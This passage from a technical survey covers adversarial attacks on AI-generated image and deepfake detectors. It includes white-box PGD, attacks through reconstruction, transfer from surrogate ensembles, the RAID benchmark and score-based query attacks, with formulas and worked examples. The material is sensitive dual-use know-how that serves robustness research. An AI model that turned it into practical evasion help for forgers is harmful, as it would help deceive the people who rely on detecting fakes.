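They also compared the detector with a network of the same architecture that sorts ordinary photographs into ImageNet's object categories. Reducing that classifier to chance took an ℓ2 change more than 16 times larger (elsewhere in the paper they put the ratio at roughly 10). To see why the detector was so sensitive, they averaged the perturbations from 2,000 attacked StyleGAN images and found a regular grid that lined up with the 8 × 8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected a JPEG artefact in the training data but had not confirmed it. For example, if the real and fake training images had been compressed differently, the network could have learned to recognise compression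 as well as synthesis.

If the suspicion is right, some of the extreme fragility is specific to one training set. The training set probably doesn't explain all of it, because Carlini and Farid also attacked a detector by Joel Frank and colleagues that looks for frequency artefacts and identifies which generator made an image. They reduced its true positive rate on ProGAN images from 99% to 0% by flipping the lowest bit in half the pixels, and counted the attack as a success only when the label changed to "real".

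### Newer classifiers

Later detectors use larger networks, often pretrained on huge image collections, and most of them fail the same test. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports PGD attacks at 8/255 on both real and fake images against five recent detectors (UFD, FreqNet, NPR, FatFormer and C2P-CLIP), all of which collapsed. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026), PGD at 16/255 cut average recall (also called TPR) to 2.9%. Recall was 0% for every detector except RINE, whose result varied with the generator. The study excluded several detectors that already missed many fakes without an attack, since a further drop in their recall would mean little.

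*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports a more mixed result for detectors built on three pretrained networks. The attack success rate here is the share of the detector's correct labels that the attack made incorrect.

| Pretrained network | AUC before PGD | AUC after PGD | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.88 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Swin | 0.79 | 0.00 | 100% |
| DINOv2 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 62% |

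An AUC of 0.32 is still worse than guessing. But PGD failed on 38% of the images against DINOv2, and the figures alone don't show whether that detector is more robust or whether PGD needed more steps against it.

### Attacking through a reconstruction

Some detectors reconstruct the image with a generative model and measure how far the result differs from the original, on the theory that a generator reproduces its own output more faithfully than a real photograph. DIRE uses a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step. It turns the image into noise and back, then gives the pixel differences to a classifier. LaRE² saves time by adding noise once to a compressed version of the image and measuring how badly the diffusion model predicts that noise. AEROBLADE skips diffusion and passes the image through the generator's autoencoder, the part that compresses and decompresses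 pictures. It labels the image fake if the output is close enough to the input.

An attack on a detector that uses reconstruction error has to include the reconstruction in the gradient. If $\phi$ is the step that turns an image into a reconstruction error, the attack tries to increase the loss $L(f(\phi(x+\delta)), y)$, and the gradient has to pass back through $f$ and then $\phi$. For DIRE this takes a lot of computation and memory, because $\phi$ runs a large network many times and the usual method of computing gradients stores every intermediate result.

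A white-box test can make a detector look strong if the attack's gradient leaves out part of the detector. In *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested face detectors with what they call white-box PGD. Without any special training, a ResNet and a vision transformer fell to 0% accuracy on all five datasets, while DIRE, which classifies images by their reconstruction error, kept between 39% and 99.7%. They credited the denoising effect of the reconstruction. But in their published training algorithm, the attack takes its gradient from the classifier applied to the image itself, before the reconstruction. If they attacked the finished detector in the same way, they were optimising against the classifier's output on the original image, which DIRE never computes.

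Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, included the reconstruction in the attack. They avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the diffusion process, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of diffusion steps. They tested DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE on images from four generators (ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX and VQDM), with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images per generator. The attack, a 100-step version of PGD with an adaptive step size and a budget of 8/255, perturbed both real and fake images. Robust accuracy fell to nearly 0% in all twelve combinations of detector and generator. Random noise of the same maximum size lowered accuracy far less, leaving DIRE at about 85% and LaRE² at about 75% on FLUX images.

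The faces and generators differ from those in Sun and colleagues' study, so the results aren't directly comparable. The attack is still the most likely reason for the gap, since DIRE was the most fragile of the three detectors once the gradient went through the reconstruction.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues also tested perturbations computed on one detector against others. When the target used a different method and was trained on a different generator's images, its accuracy ended between 49% and 52%. They interpret this as strong transfer, but a detector that gives every image the same label also scores 50% on a balanced test set, and they found that this is largely what happened. They call it deterministic collapse and think that a detector falls back on a default label when its input is unfamiliar. When they gave the detectors pure noise, AEROBLADE labelled all of it real, while the DIRE model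 trained on ADM images labelled all of it fake. A forger benefits only when the default is "real", but either default makes the detector useless to its operator.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, concentrated on detectors that use only the autoencoder and no trained classifier. Besides AEROBLADE they tested HFI and RDD, which correct the reconstruction error for things like plain backgrounds. With no classifier to attack, they raised the reconstruction error itself. Writing $\mathcal{E}$ for the autoencoder's encoder and $\mathcal{D}$ for its decoder, their two objectives were

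$$L_{\text{latent}} = \|\mathcal{E}(x) - \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)\|_2, \qquad L_{\text{pixel}} = \text{LPIPS}\big(x+\delta,\ \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x+\delta))\big).$$

The first attack moves the compressed version of the image away from its original value. The second directly increases the distance between the image and its reconstruction, as measured by LPIPS, a score of perceptual difference that the detectors also use. The test set was small, with 300 fakes from Midjourney, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 100 real photographs, all at 512 × 512 pixels. Only the fakes were attacked. Detection generally became unreliable, with an AUC of 0.5 or less, at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. The pixel attack was stronger but left more visible traces.

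The attack doesn't use the detector, so the same attacked images were used against all three detectors. It also remained effective when the detector used a different autoencoder from the one attacked. Secrecy offers little protection here, because a forger who made a picture with an open model already has the autoencoder that the detector would ideally use.

Demchenko and colleagues conclude that the weakness is inherent to the approach and would probably affect future detectors of this kind, but one of their experiments suggests that a second score could reduce it. The full version of RDD includes such a score, based on how well the diffusion model can denoise the compressed image. On 100 Midjourney pictures, this score became better at spotting fakes as the perturbation grew. It weakened the latent attack considerably, but the pixel attack much less. However, neither attack was designed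 to fool the second score, and an attacker who knew about it could add it to the objective.

### Steps, step size, restarts and loss

An attack success rate of 100% is easy to verify by running the detector on each image. A lower rate is only an estimate of how often the detector can be fooled, so the attack's settings matter most when the detector seems to do well.

The simplest mistake is to run the attack for too few steps. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, cite two defences whose original evaluations used 7 and 10 steps of PGD and overstated their robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests that, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of one brightness level, white-box attacks on common image sets generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. It adds that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Stopping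 early would have overstated the robustness of LaRE², a reconstruction-based detector. At small budgets, its accuracy on ADM and FLUX images held up at first, then fell towards zero as the steps continued.

The step size has to suit the number of steps. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and a step of 1, a pixel that starts at one end of its permitted range needs 16 steps to reach the other, so a ten-step attack can't reach every allowed image. Demchenko and colleagues set the step to $2\varepsilon/n$ for $n = 20$ steps, which is just enough to cross the range once. If the steps are too large, the attack keeps jumping over the best point.

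Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated the choice of step size with Auto-PGD, the adaptive attack that Jiang, Yi and colleagues used. Auto-PGD starts with a large step of $2\varepsilon$ and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss has stopped improving. The evaluator chooses only the number of steps. Croce and Hein combined Auto-PGD with other attacks in a package called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but two models, and by more than 10% for 13 of them.

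The attack's starting point also matters, since a run can get stuck. Testers therefore repeat the attack from several random points within the budget and count an image as broken if any run succeeds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that at least 10 starting points have worked well. More steps can't always replace restarts. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), a classifier of small images was 57.4% accurate under a standard attack and 57.2% accurate under one with 100 steps. Accuracy was 52.9% under an attack with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, measured on a subset of 1,000 images.

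The choice of loss matters because rounding can erase the gradient that PGD needs. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the gap between the logits, multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the detector gives to the true label. This factor was 0.32 in the worked PGD example, but it is about two billionths for a very confident detector with a logit gap of 20. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so small values are a problem only if the computer rounds them to zero, which it may do. Croce and Hein found a published model on which nearly every gradient entry was rounded to zero. Dividing the model's logits by a constant, which doesn't change its predicted labels, made PGD work much better.

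A loss based on the logits avoids the factor $1-p$. Carlini and Wagner's loss is the difference between the logits. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio also divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. A detector that outputs only "real" and "fake" has no third logit, so the part of AutoAttack that uses this ratio can't be applied to it. The plain difference is a good substitute because rescaling the logits doesn't change the signs of its gradient.

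### Has the attack converged?

The standard check is to double the number of steps. If the success rate goes up, the first run was too short. Pintor and colleagues offer a numerical version that needs no second run. The evaluator records the best loss so far, $\hat{L}$, after every step and computes

$$D = \frac{|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}},$$

the share of the total improvement that came in the last 10 of $n$ steps. If $D$ is 1% or more, the attack was still making progress. Suppose a 100-step attack lowers the quantity it is minimising from 2.00 to −0.40, and it stood at −0.35 after step 90. Then $D$ is 0.05/2.40, or 2.1%, and the evaluator should run it for longer.

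Attack software can also discard successful results. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image of the run, even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. An evaluation should keep the best image from the run. For a deepfake detector, it should also save that image as an ordinary 8-bit file and test the file, because Carlini and Farid's first attack stopped working once its images were saved that way.

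Another check is to remove the perturbation budget. The attack could then replace the image with one from the other class, so if it still fails, it must be faulty. Pintor and colleagues recommend this check for finding attacks that get stuck in flat regions of the loss. Useless gradients can cause the same failure and need separate tests.

These checks find known mistakes, so a detector can pass them all and still fail against a better attack. Pintor and colleagues and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* both warn about this.

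A larger budget should never help the detector either, because any perturbation that fits within 4/255 also fits within 10/255. But in Demchenko and colleagues' results for the latent attack on HFI with one of the autoencoders, the AUC settles at about 0.4 after 4/255 and then rises slightly. Their finding that HFI is vulnerable still holds, since 0.4 is already below chance. Their ranking, with RDD the most robust and AEROBLADE the least, is less certain, because it assumes that attacks of only 20 steps came equally close to the worst case for each detector.

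## How well do attacks work when the detector is only partly known?

An attacker without a detector's weights can't compute its gradient, so the usual approach is a transfer attack. The attacker computes the perturbation on one or more detectors they own, called surrogates, and then applies it to the target. The attack's success depends largely on what the surrogates and the target have in common.

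### Why a perturbation for one detector can fool another

In this example, the target is again the three-pixel detector with weights 0.10, −0.20 and 0.05, which gave the original fake a score of 0.88. The attacker doesn't know these weights but has three surrogates of the same kind, A, B and C. The attacker moves each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps in whichever direction lowers a surrogate's score, then submits the altered image to the target.

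| Attack computed on | Weights | Altered pixels | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A | 0.12, −0.15, −0.04 | 112, 88, 11 | 0.50 |
| Surrogate B | −0.05, −0.18, 0.06 | 128, 88, 0 | 0.74 |
| Surrogate C | 0.09, 0.06, 0.07 | 112, 72, 0 | 0.93 |
| Average of A, B and C | 0.05, −0.09, 0.03 | 112, 88, 0 | 0.37 |
| The target itself | 0.10, −0.20, 0.05 | 112, 88, 0 | 0.37 |

Each surrogate has one weight with the wrong sign, so each attack moves one pixel the wrong way. None of the three attacks flips the label, since a score of exactly 0.50 still counts as fake, and the attack on C makes the fake easier to detect. The errors cancel in the average, so attacking the average gives the same image as the white-box attack.

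The more pixels an image has, the more weight signs an attacker can get wrong and still succeed. In the earlier linear example with 150,528 input values, a white-box attack lowered the logit by 5.9 for each brightness step of budget. If all the weights are the same size and the surrogate has the right sign for only 60% of them, the drop is a fifth of that, about 1.2 per step. A budget of 8/255 still lowers the logit by 9.4, enough to flip almost any verdict. The smaller drop per step is also why transfer attacks usually need larger budgets than white-box attacks.

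The signs agree more often than chance because the detectors learn the same task. Carlini and Farid argue that classifiers trained to solve the same problem learn similar decision boundaries, even with different architectures and training data. *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues, 2021) mapped which pixels most affected the output of several face detectors and found similar areas across them, including the edges of the face, the eyes, the lips and the teeth. Detectors can be sensitive to the same area in different directions, so the transfer tests are better evidence.

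### Making the attack less specific to its surrogates

The ensemble attack does for real detectors what the average did in the table. With $M$ surrogates, it looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L\big(f_m(\pi_m(x+\delta)),\,y\big),$$

where $f_m$ is surrogate $m$, $\pi_m$ is its preprocessing, $y$ is the true label and $L$ is the loss. Eddoubi and colleagues used this formula to build RAID. At each PGD step they average the surrogates' gradients and move the image along the sign of the average.

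With the cross-entropy loss, each surrogate's gradient again includes the factor $1-p$. This factor is 0.01 for a surrogate that is still 99% sure the image is fake, and 0.99 for one that the attack has already pushed down to 1%. The surrogates that are already fooled therefore dominate the average gradient. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) avoids this by minimising a weighted sum of the logits for "fake". It tunes the weights to the difficulty of each detector and doubles the weight for images that still score above 0.5.

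Momentum reduces the influence of any single step. Instead of the current gradient, the attack follows a running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t)\|_1}.$$

Here $L$ is the quantity the attack is lowering, and the division stops steps with large gradients from dominating. Kim and colleagues set $\mu$ to 1, so all past steps count equally. If the normalised gradient for one pixel is 0.02, then 0.03, then −0.01, the total is 0.04, so the attack keeps changing the pixel in the same direction. The idea is that a direction that persists across steps is more likely to work on other detectors than one that keeps reversing, which tends to reflect local quirks of the surrogates.

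Random input changes address differences in preprocessing. Neekhara and colleagues averaged the attacker's loss over $n$ randomly altered copies of the frame:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(Z(t_i(x))_{\text{fake}} - Z(t_i(x))_{\text{real}},\ 0\big).$$

$Z$ gives the logits and each $t_i$ is a random change to the image. These changes shift the image by up to 20 pixels each way, because different face trackers crop the face slightly differently. They also shrink and re-enlarge it, and add noise. This is expectation over transformation (EoT) applied to differences between detectors.

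Running an attack for more steps doesn't always help, unlike in a white-box test. Eddoubi and colleagues stop after 10 steps because longer runs tend to overfit the surrogates. When they tried up to 30 steps, their success rate changed by at most 4.6 percentage points.

### The first transfer attacks on deepfake detectors

In 2020, Carlini and Farid tested whether an attacker could fool a detector by using a surrogate they had trained themselves. The surrogate, an 18-layer ResNet, had no pretraining and a simpler training pipeline than the target's. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with the target's 0.96. They computed the attack on the surrogate, changing no pixel value by more than one brightness step, and the surrogate's AUC fell to 0.003. The same images reduced the target's AUC to 0.22.

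The attack was weaker than the white-box attacks, but the surrogate didn't need to share the target's architecture or match its accuracy. However, it was trained on the same kind of fakes as the target, and the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would have worked otherwise.

Neekhara and colleagues tested four face detectors from the top three entries to the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public competition. They attacked 100 fake and 100 real videos with a budget of 16/255, and measured success as the share of correctly labelled videos whose label the attack flipped. Every white-box attack succeeded. Averaged over the twelve pairs of different detectors, attacks transferred 38% of the time without random input changes and 61% with them.

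Part of this gain may come from larger perturbations. The attack stopped once the surrogate was fooled, and fooling it under every random change took more distortion. The mean ℓ∞ distance rose from about 2.0 to 3.4 brightness steps.

Neekhara and colleagues attributed poor transfer between detectors to differences in face tracking and preprocessing. But two of the four detectors, both from one team, used the same face tracker, and attacks between them still succeeded only 12% and 22% of the time when the attack didn't include random changes, so differences in cropping can't be the whole explanation. Architecture also mattered. Attacks between the two EfficientNet-B7 detectors succeeded 89% and 99% of the time when the attack included random changes.

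They also computed noise patterns that an attacker could add unchanged to every frame of any video. At a magnitude of 40/255, these were more visible than the other perturbations, but the best one fooled the three detectors it wasn't computed on for 75% to 94.5% of videos. A forger could reuse such a pattern without knowing anything about gradients.

### What each missing piece of knowledge costs

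Serrano and colleagues used the DUMB cases to compare attackers with different knowledge. They tested the detectors Xception, UCF, RECCE, SPSL and SRM, the last two of which look for traces in image frequencies. The three attacks, each with a budget of 9/255, were FGSM, PGD with four steps, and FPBA, which alters frequencies as well as pixels. The table gives the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified.

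| Case | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: same images, same model | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| C3: same images, different model | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| C5: different images, same model | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| C7: different images, different model | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

In C3 the attacker has neither the target's architecture nor its weights, and compared with C1, PGD does 9.8 points worse, FGSM 15.2 and FPBA 25.9. The study didn't test an attacker with the right architecture but different weights, so its results don't separate the effects of losing each. Although FPBA is designed to fool detectors of generated images, it transferred worse than plain PGD.

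It is harder to tell from C5 and C7 how much success an attacker loses by knowing less about the detector, because only the attacked images change and the attacker still shares the target's training data. According to the study's formula, the C5 attack on each detector is generated from that same detector, which makes it a white-box attack. PGD should therefore succeed nearly every time at this budget, as it does in C1. Its 65.1% success rate suggests that something limited the attack, perhaps the four steps. In C7 the attacker also lacks the model, but PGD does slightly better. Lacking the model therefore caused no measurable drop in success on unfamiliar images, and the 34.5-point gap between C1 and C5 is weak evidence of the value of training data.

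Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) give a cleaner estimate in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 face detectors, one for every combination of six backbones (the main network inside the detector), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training fakes. They then attacked 2,000 fakes on each detector, with perturbations of up to 8/255, and tested the altered fakes on the other 59. Their success rate counts only fakes that the target detector caught before the attack.

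They used a version of AutoAttack and an attack called CW-EoT, which combined a loss on the logits with small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise. To isolate each factor, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that didn't, holding the other factors fixed. The table shows how many percentage points each shared factor added to the attack success rate.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EoT |
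|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training fakes | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer), different backbone | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Which knowledge helps an attacker most therefore depends on the attack. With AutoAttack it is the backbone, while CW-EoT gains more from matching the pretraining and the training fakes. Pretraining is easy to match because many developers start from the same public checkpoints. These estimates come from one training run per configuration, and many detectors were weak on types of fake they had not trained on. The average AUC on a mixture of fakes was 75.3%.

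The overall transfer rates were 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EoT, far below the 89.8% that Serrano and colleagues found for PGD in C3. Serrano and colleagues gave all their detectors the same training data and counted mistakes that the detectors would have made anyway. These differences don't fully explain the gap, because even the pairs in the 60-detector study that shared training fakes averaged only 21% to 37% under CW-EoT. A tester can get almost any transfer rate by choosing the detectors, which is a good reason to distrust a single figure.

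Mamede and colleagues also measured how many fakes could fool the target when attacked using at least one of the surrogates. They excluded every surrogate that had the target's backbone or whose training data included all of the target's fakes. This left 30 or 40 surrogates, which gave 60 or 80 attacked versions of each fake. For an average target, at least one version fooled the detector for 64.5% of the fakes. When they excluded only the target itself, the figure was 96.4%.

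These figures are upper bounds, because a forger with 60 versions of a picture wouldn't know which one to post without some feedback from the target detector. They still show that a detector's resistance to attacks made with one surrogate, or with the average surrogate, is poor evidence of robustness.

The two studies that used random input changes both found better transfer, but neither shows that the random changes caused it. In the older study the perturbations also grew, and in the newer one CW-EoT also used a different loss from AutoAttack. Eddoubi and colleagues expect that optimising against random changes would reduce transfer to unseen detectors, but they didn't test it. The evidence so far is against this, especially for face detectors that crop differently.

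Reconstruction-based detectors share a principle as well as components. Jiang, Yi and colleagues found that a perturbation computed on a detector trained on one generator's images almost always fooled detectors trained on another's. Their attacker knew the detection method. Demchenko and colleagues varied the autoencoder that the detector uses to reconstruct the image. Detectors using the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder usually held up best, whichever autoencoder was attacked. Attacks on the FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5 autoencoder did the most damage to detectors using the same one. Knowing the exact autoencoder therefore still helps the attacker, even though the attack works without it.

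### RAID

RAID is a fixed set of attacked images that anyone can run through a detector, so evaluators don't have to choose a surrogate. Eddoubi and colleagues started with 24,000 images, 4,800 real and the rest from four text-to-image models. They perturbed each image to fool seven detectors at once. Three attacks at three budgets (8/255, 16/255 and 32/255) gave nine versions of each image, or 216,000 in total. Their reported experiments use the PGD versions.

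Three of the seven detectors use CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions: those by Ojha and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Koutlis and Papadopoulos. Three others are convolutional networks: one by Corvi and colleagues, one by Chen and colleagues with a ConvNeXt backbone, and the ResNet-50 by Sheng-Yu Wang's group that Carlini and Farid attacked. The seventh, by Cavia and colleagues, examines small patches. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four of the seven, including the ResNet-50, on images from the same collection as the test set.

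Before building the full set, they tested how attacks on one detector affected the others. The table shows each detector's AUC at 16/255.

| Target | Attack on the target itself | Attack on Ojha's CLIP detector | Attack on Wang's ResNet-50 | Attack on the six other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojha (CLIP) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Chen (CLIP) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Koutlis (CLIP) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
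| Wang (ResNet-50) | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Corvi (convolutional) | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Chen (ConvNeXt) | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Cavia (patches) | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

White-box attacks defeated every detector, though the AUC of Koutlis and Papadopoulos's detector rose slightly with the perturbation budget, from 0.03 at 8/255 to 0.05 at 16/255 and 0.07 at 32/255. A larger budget can't make a detector safer, so the ten-step attack probably did not find the worst case for that detector.

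Attacks computed on a single surrogate transferred mostly to detectors with the same backbone. A perturbation computed on Ojha's detector severely degraded the other CLIP detectors but barely affected the ResNet-50, and the reverse held for perturbations computed on the ResNet-50. Whichever surrogate was used, at least one target was almost unaffected.

The last column gives the leave-one-out results, in which the attacker uses six detectors as surrogates to attack the seventh. This attack worked on all seven, with AUCs between 0.02 and 0.36. A single surrogate can be stronger. Against the ResNet-50, an attack on Corvi's detector alone lowered the AUC to 0.01, compared with 0.26 for the ensemble. But the attacker needs to know the target's family to pick that surrogate, which the ensemble attack does not require.

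Eddoubi and colleagues define the success rate as the percentage by which the AUC falls from its value on clean images. The leave-one-out attack's success rate was 48% to 94% at 8/255, depending on the target, and 62% to 99% at 32/255. In a smaller experiment, the attack averaged 65% to 87% across the budgets, while random noise of the same maximum size averaged 10% to 16%. On images from 11 other text-to-image models, success rates were 40% to 97% at 16/255.

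The Common Weakness Attack, designed for transfer from ensembles, averaged 86% at 8/255, compared with 71% for PGD. Against the ResNet-50, it reached 94% and PGD reached 54%. At 32/255 the two were about equal. A developer who wants a demanding test at small budgets would therefore benefit from also using the Common Weakness Attack part of RAID.

The finished set had a more mixed effect on detectors that played no part in making it. Five of these had independent developers and published weights. At 16/255, OmniAID's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and DDA's from 0.93 to 0.34, while AIDE, Effort and DDD lost between 20% and 25% of their AUC and stayed above 0.5. Four simpler detectors, trained on images from the same collection as the test images, lost 13% to 28%. Three of those four lost less than 15%, no more than the detectors in the ensemble lost to random noise, so their loss may come from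 general sensitivity to noise instead of from transfer.

A shared backbone doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer either. According to Kim and colleagues, Effort is a fine-tuned CLIP network, and three of RAID's surrogates use CLIP, yet Effort was among the less affected detectors. Fine-tuning may have made it different enough from the surrogates to weaken the attack, but nobody has tested that explanation.

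Eddoubi and colleagues also tested two commercial detectors on 50 real and 50 generated images, each with and without the perturbation. On average, the share of generated images they caught fell from 63% to 22% with the perturbation, and the detectors labelled all the real images correctly. Fifty images are too few for a precise estimate, but this experiment is the closest in the study to a real forger's position, because the researchers had no information about how the detectors worked.

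### Why a failure tells more than a pass

A detector that fails on RAID has mislabelled specific images altered within a stated perturbation budget. The attacker made these images without access to the detector, so anyone with the same surrogate models could have made them. An attacker who knew more about the detector could do at least as well. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore treat failure on RAID as a strong sign that a detector isn't robust.

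How much a failure matters still depends on the budget. Eddoubi and colleagues measured how much the perturbations distorted the images, and don't describe them as imperceptible. On SSIM, a similarity score on which identical images get 1, the attacked images averaged 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. The researchers still recommend that developers report results at the two larger budgets. A forger who wants a convincing portrait may not be able to use changes that large, so the result at 8/255 is worth reporting as well. The clean AUC is also needed, since a detector that scores badly on RAID may already have done badly on the unattacked images.

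Passing RAID is weak evidence of robustness because it may only mean that the target differs from the seven surrogates. In the table above, for example, Wang's ResNet-50 would have passed with an AUC of 0.93 if RAID had been built with only Ojha's detector as a surrogate, although a direct attack takes it to 0.00. Using seven surrogates makes such a mismatch less likely but can't rule it out. One of the simpler detectors, built on the pretrained network DINOv2, kept an AUC of 0.73 on RAID at 16/255. *Backbone is All You Need* directly attacked a different DINOv2-based detector and reduced its AUC to 0.32.

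Eddoubi and colleagues also say that RAID's fixed set of images will need new generators to stay relevant. Because the images are public, a developer could train a detector on them and pass the test without making the detector any harder to attack. RAID works best as a quick first screen. Failing it is enough to show that a detector is vulnerable, but a detector that passes should go on to a white-box test.

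### A competition against unseen detectors

The surrogates and targets in these studies were mostly public detectors that the testers chose themselves. ImageCLEF's 2026 deepfake task included targets that the attackers couldn't choose. Participants generated fake faces, and the organisers scored them against their own detectors and those that other participants had entered in the detection half of the task.

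Kim and colleagues submitted 1,002 faces of 335 people. They attacked 12 detectors together, using momentum, random resizing and simulated compression, with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. Before submitting, they tested the images on five groups of detectors not used in the attack, and 89% to 100% of the fakes evaded them. In the official scoring, 90% evaded the organisers' detectors but only 57.6% evaded those of the other participants.

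Kim and colleagues think the organisers' detectors probably shared architectures with their own 12 surrogates, while the participants' detectors were less familiar. That would fit the RAID results. It would also explain why their check predicted the score against the organisers' detectors but not the score against the participants'. The detectors they held out for the check came from the same pool of published models as the surrogates. Holding out a few well-known detectors measures transfer to other well-known detectors, and may not predict transfer to unfamiliar ones.

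Preprocessing may have contributed. Kim and colleagues found that their perturbations were much less effective against some detectors when software cropped the image to the face first, and at 2/255 they couldn't make one perturbation work both with and without the crop.

Thresholds could also explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues' entry in the detection task used a low threshold and mislabelled between 43% and 57% of real images as fake. If other participants made similar choices, their detectors would have caught more fakes, with or without the attack, but an operator who has to limit false alarms couldn't use thresholds that low. The official scores don't cover the same faces without the perturbation, so it's unknown how many would have passed as real anyway. The 57.6% therefore measures how a whole submission did against a group of unknown detectors, and the attack's own contribution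 could be smaller.

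## What can an attacker learn by querying a hidden detector?

In the ImageCLEF competition, Kim and colleagues could only guess how their face images would do against detectors they had never seen. An attacker who can submit images to the target detector sees its output for each one. Each submission is a query, and a query attack uses the outputs to choose the next image.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) distinguishes score-based attacks, in which each answer includes a score or probability, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the label. The two commercial detectors that Eddoubi and colleagues tested return scores, while a social network may only accept or reject a post. Attacks are much more efficient when scores are available. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), strong score-based attacks on image classifiers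 can succeed within dozens of queries, whereas label-only attacks need thousands.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can measure the gradient instead of computing it. The attacker submits one copy of the image shifted slightly in some direction and another shifted equally far the opposite way. The difference between the two scores gives the slope in that direction. Measuring each of the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image separately would take 301,056 queries, so attackers shift all the values at once, in random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and average the results:

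$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x+\sigma u_i) - f(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the shift. Each term is a direction multiplied by the slope along it, so the directions that change the score most contribute most to the sum. The attacker then uses $\hat{g}$ in PGD in place of the true gradient.

The invented three-pixel detector gives the original fake a score of 0.88. The table shows four queries with a shift of 2 brightness steps.

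| Direction | Score after adding the shift | Score after subtracting it | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1 | 0.846 | 0.909 | −0.016 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 0.937 | 0.786 | +0.038 |

The estimate is (0.011, −0.027, 0.027), and the true gradient of the score is (0.010, −0.021, 0.005). The third entry is five times too large, but all three signs are right, and PGD uses only the signs. The attacker lowers pixels 1 and 3 and raises pixel 2, which brings the score to 0.37, the same as in the white-box attack. On a real image, a few dozen directions cover only a tiny part of the space, so the estimate is much noisier, and the attacker has to repeat it at every step.

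### Random search

Other score-based attacks propose a random change, submit the result and keep the change only if the score falls, without estimating a gradient. With the three-pixel detector, raising pixel 2 by 8 steps lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.60, so the attacker keeps that change. Raising pixel 1 by 8 steps then raises the score to 0.77, so the attacker discards that change and tries lowering pixel 1 instead. The score falls to 0.40 and the label flips after three queries.

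Square Attack, which Croce and Hein developed with two colleagues and included in AutoAttack, proposes changes by picking a random square and moving each colour channel inside it to one edge of the perturbation budget. The squares start large and shrink as the attack goes on. Changing a solid block usually affects a convolutional network more than changing the same number of scattered pixels. SimBA, an older method, tries a small change in one direction at a time, and BruSLe looks for a small set of pixels to change.

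### Working from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels learns little from small changes to a fake that the detector catches easily, because every nearby image gets the same label. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image the detector already labels real, such as a genuine photograph or a badly distorted copy of the fake. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes the goal as finding the closest image to the original that the model misclassifies. This is the minimum-distortion problem again, except that the attacker can't see the score.

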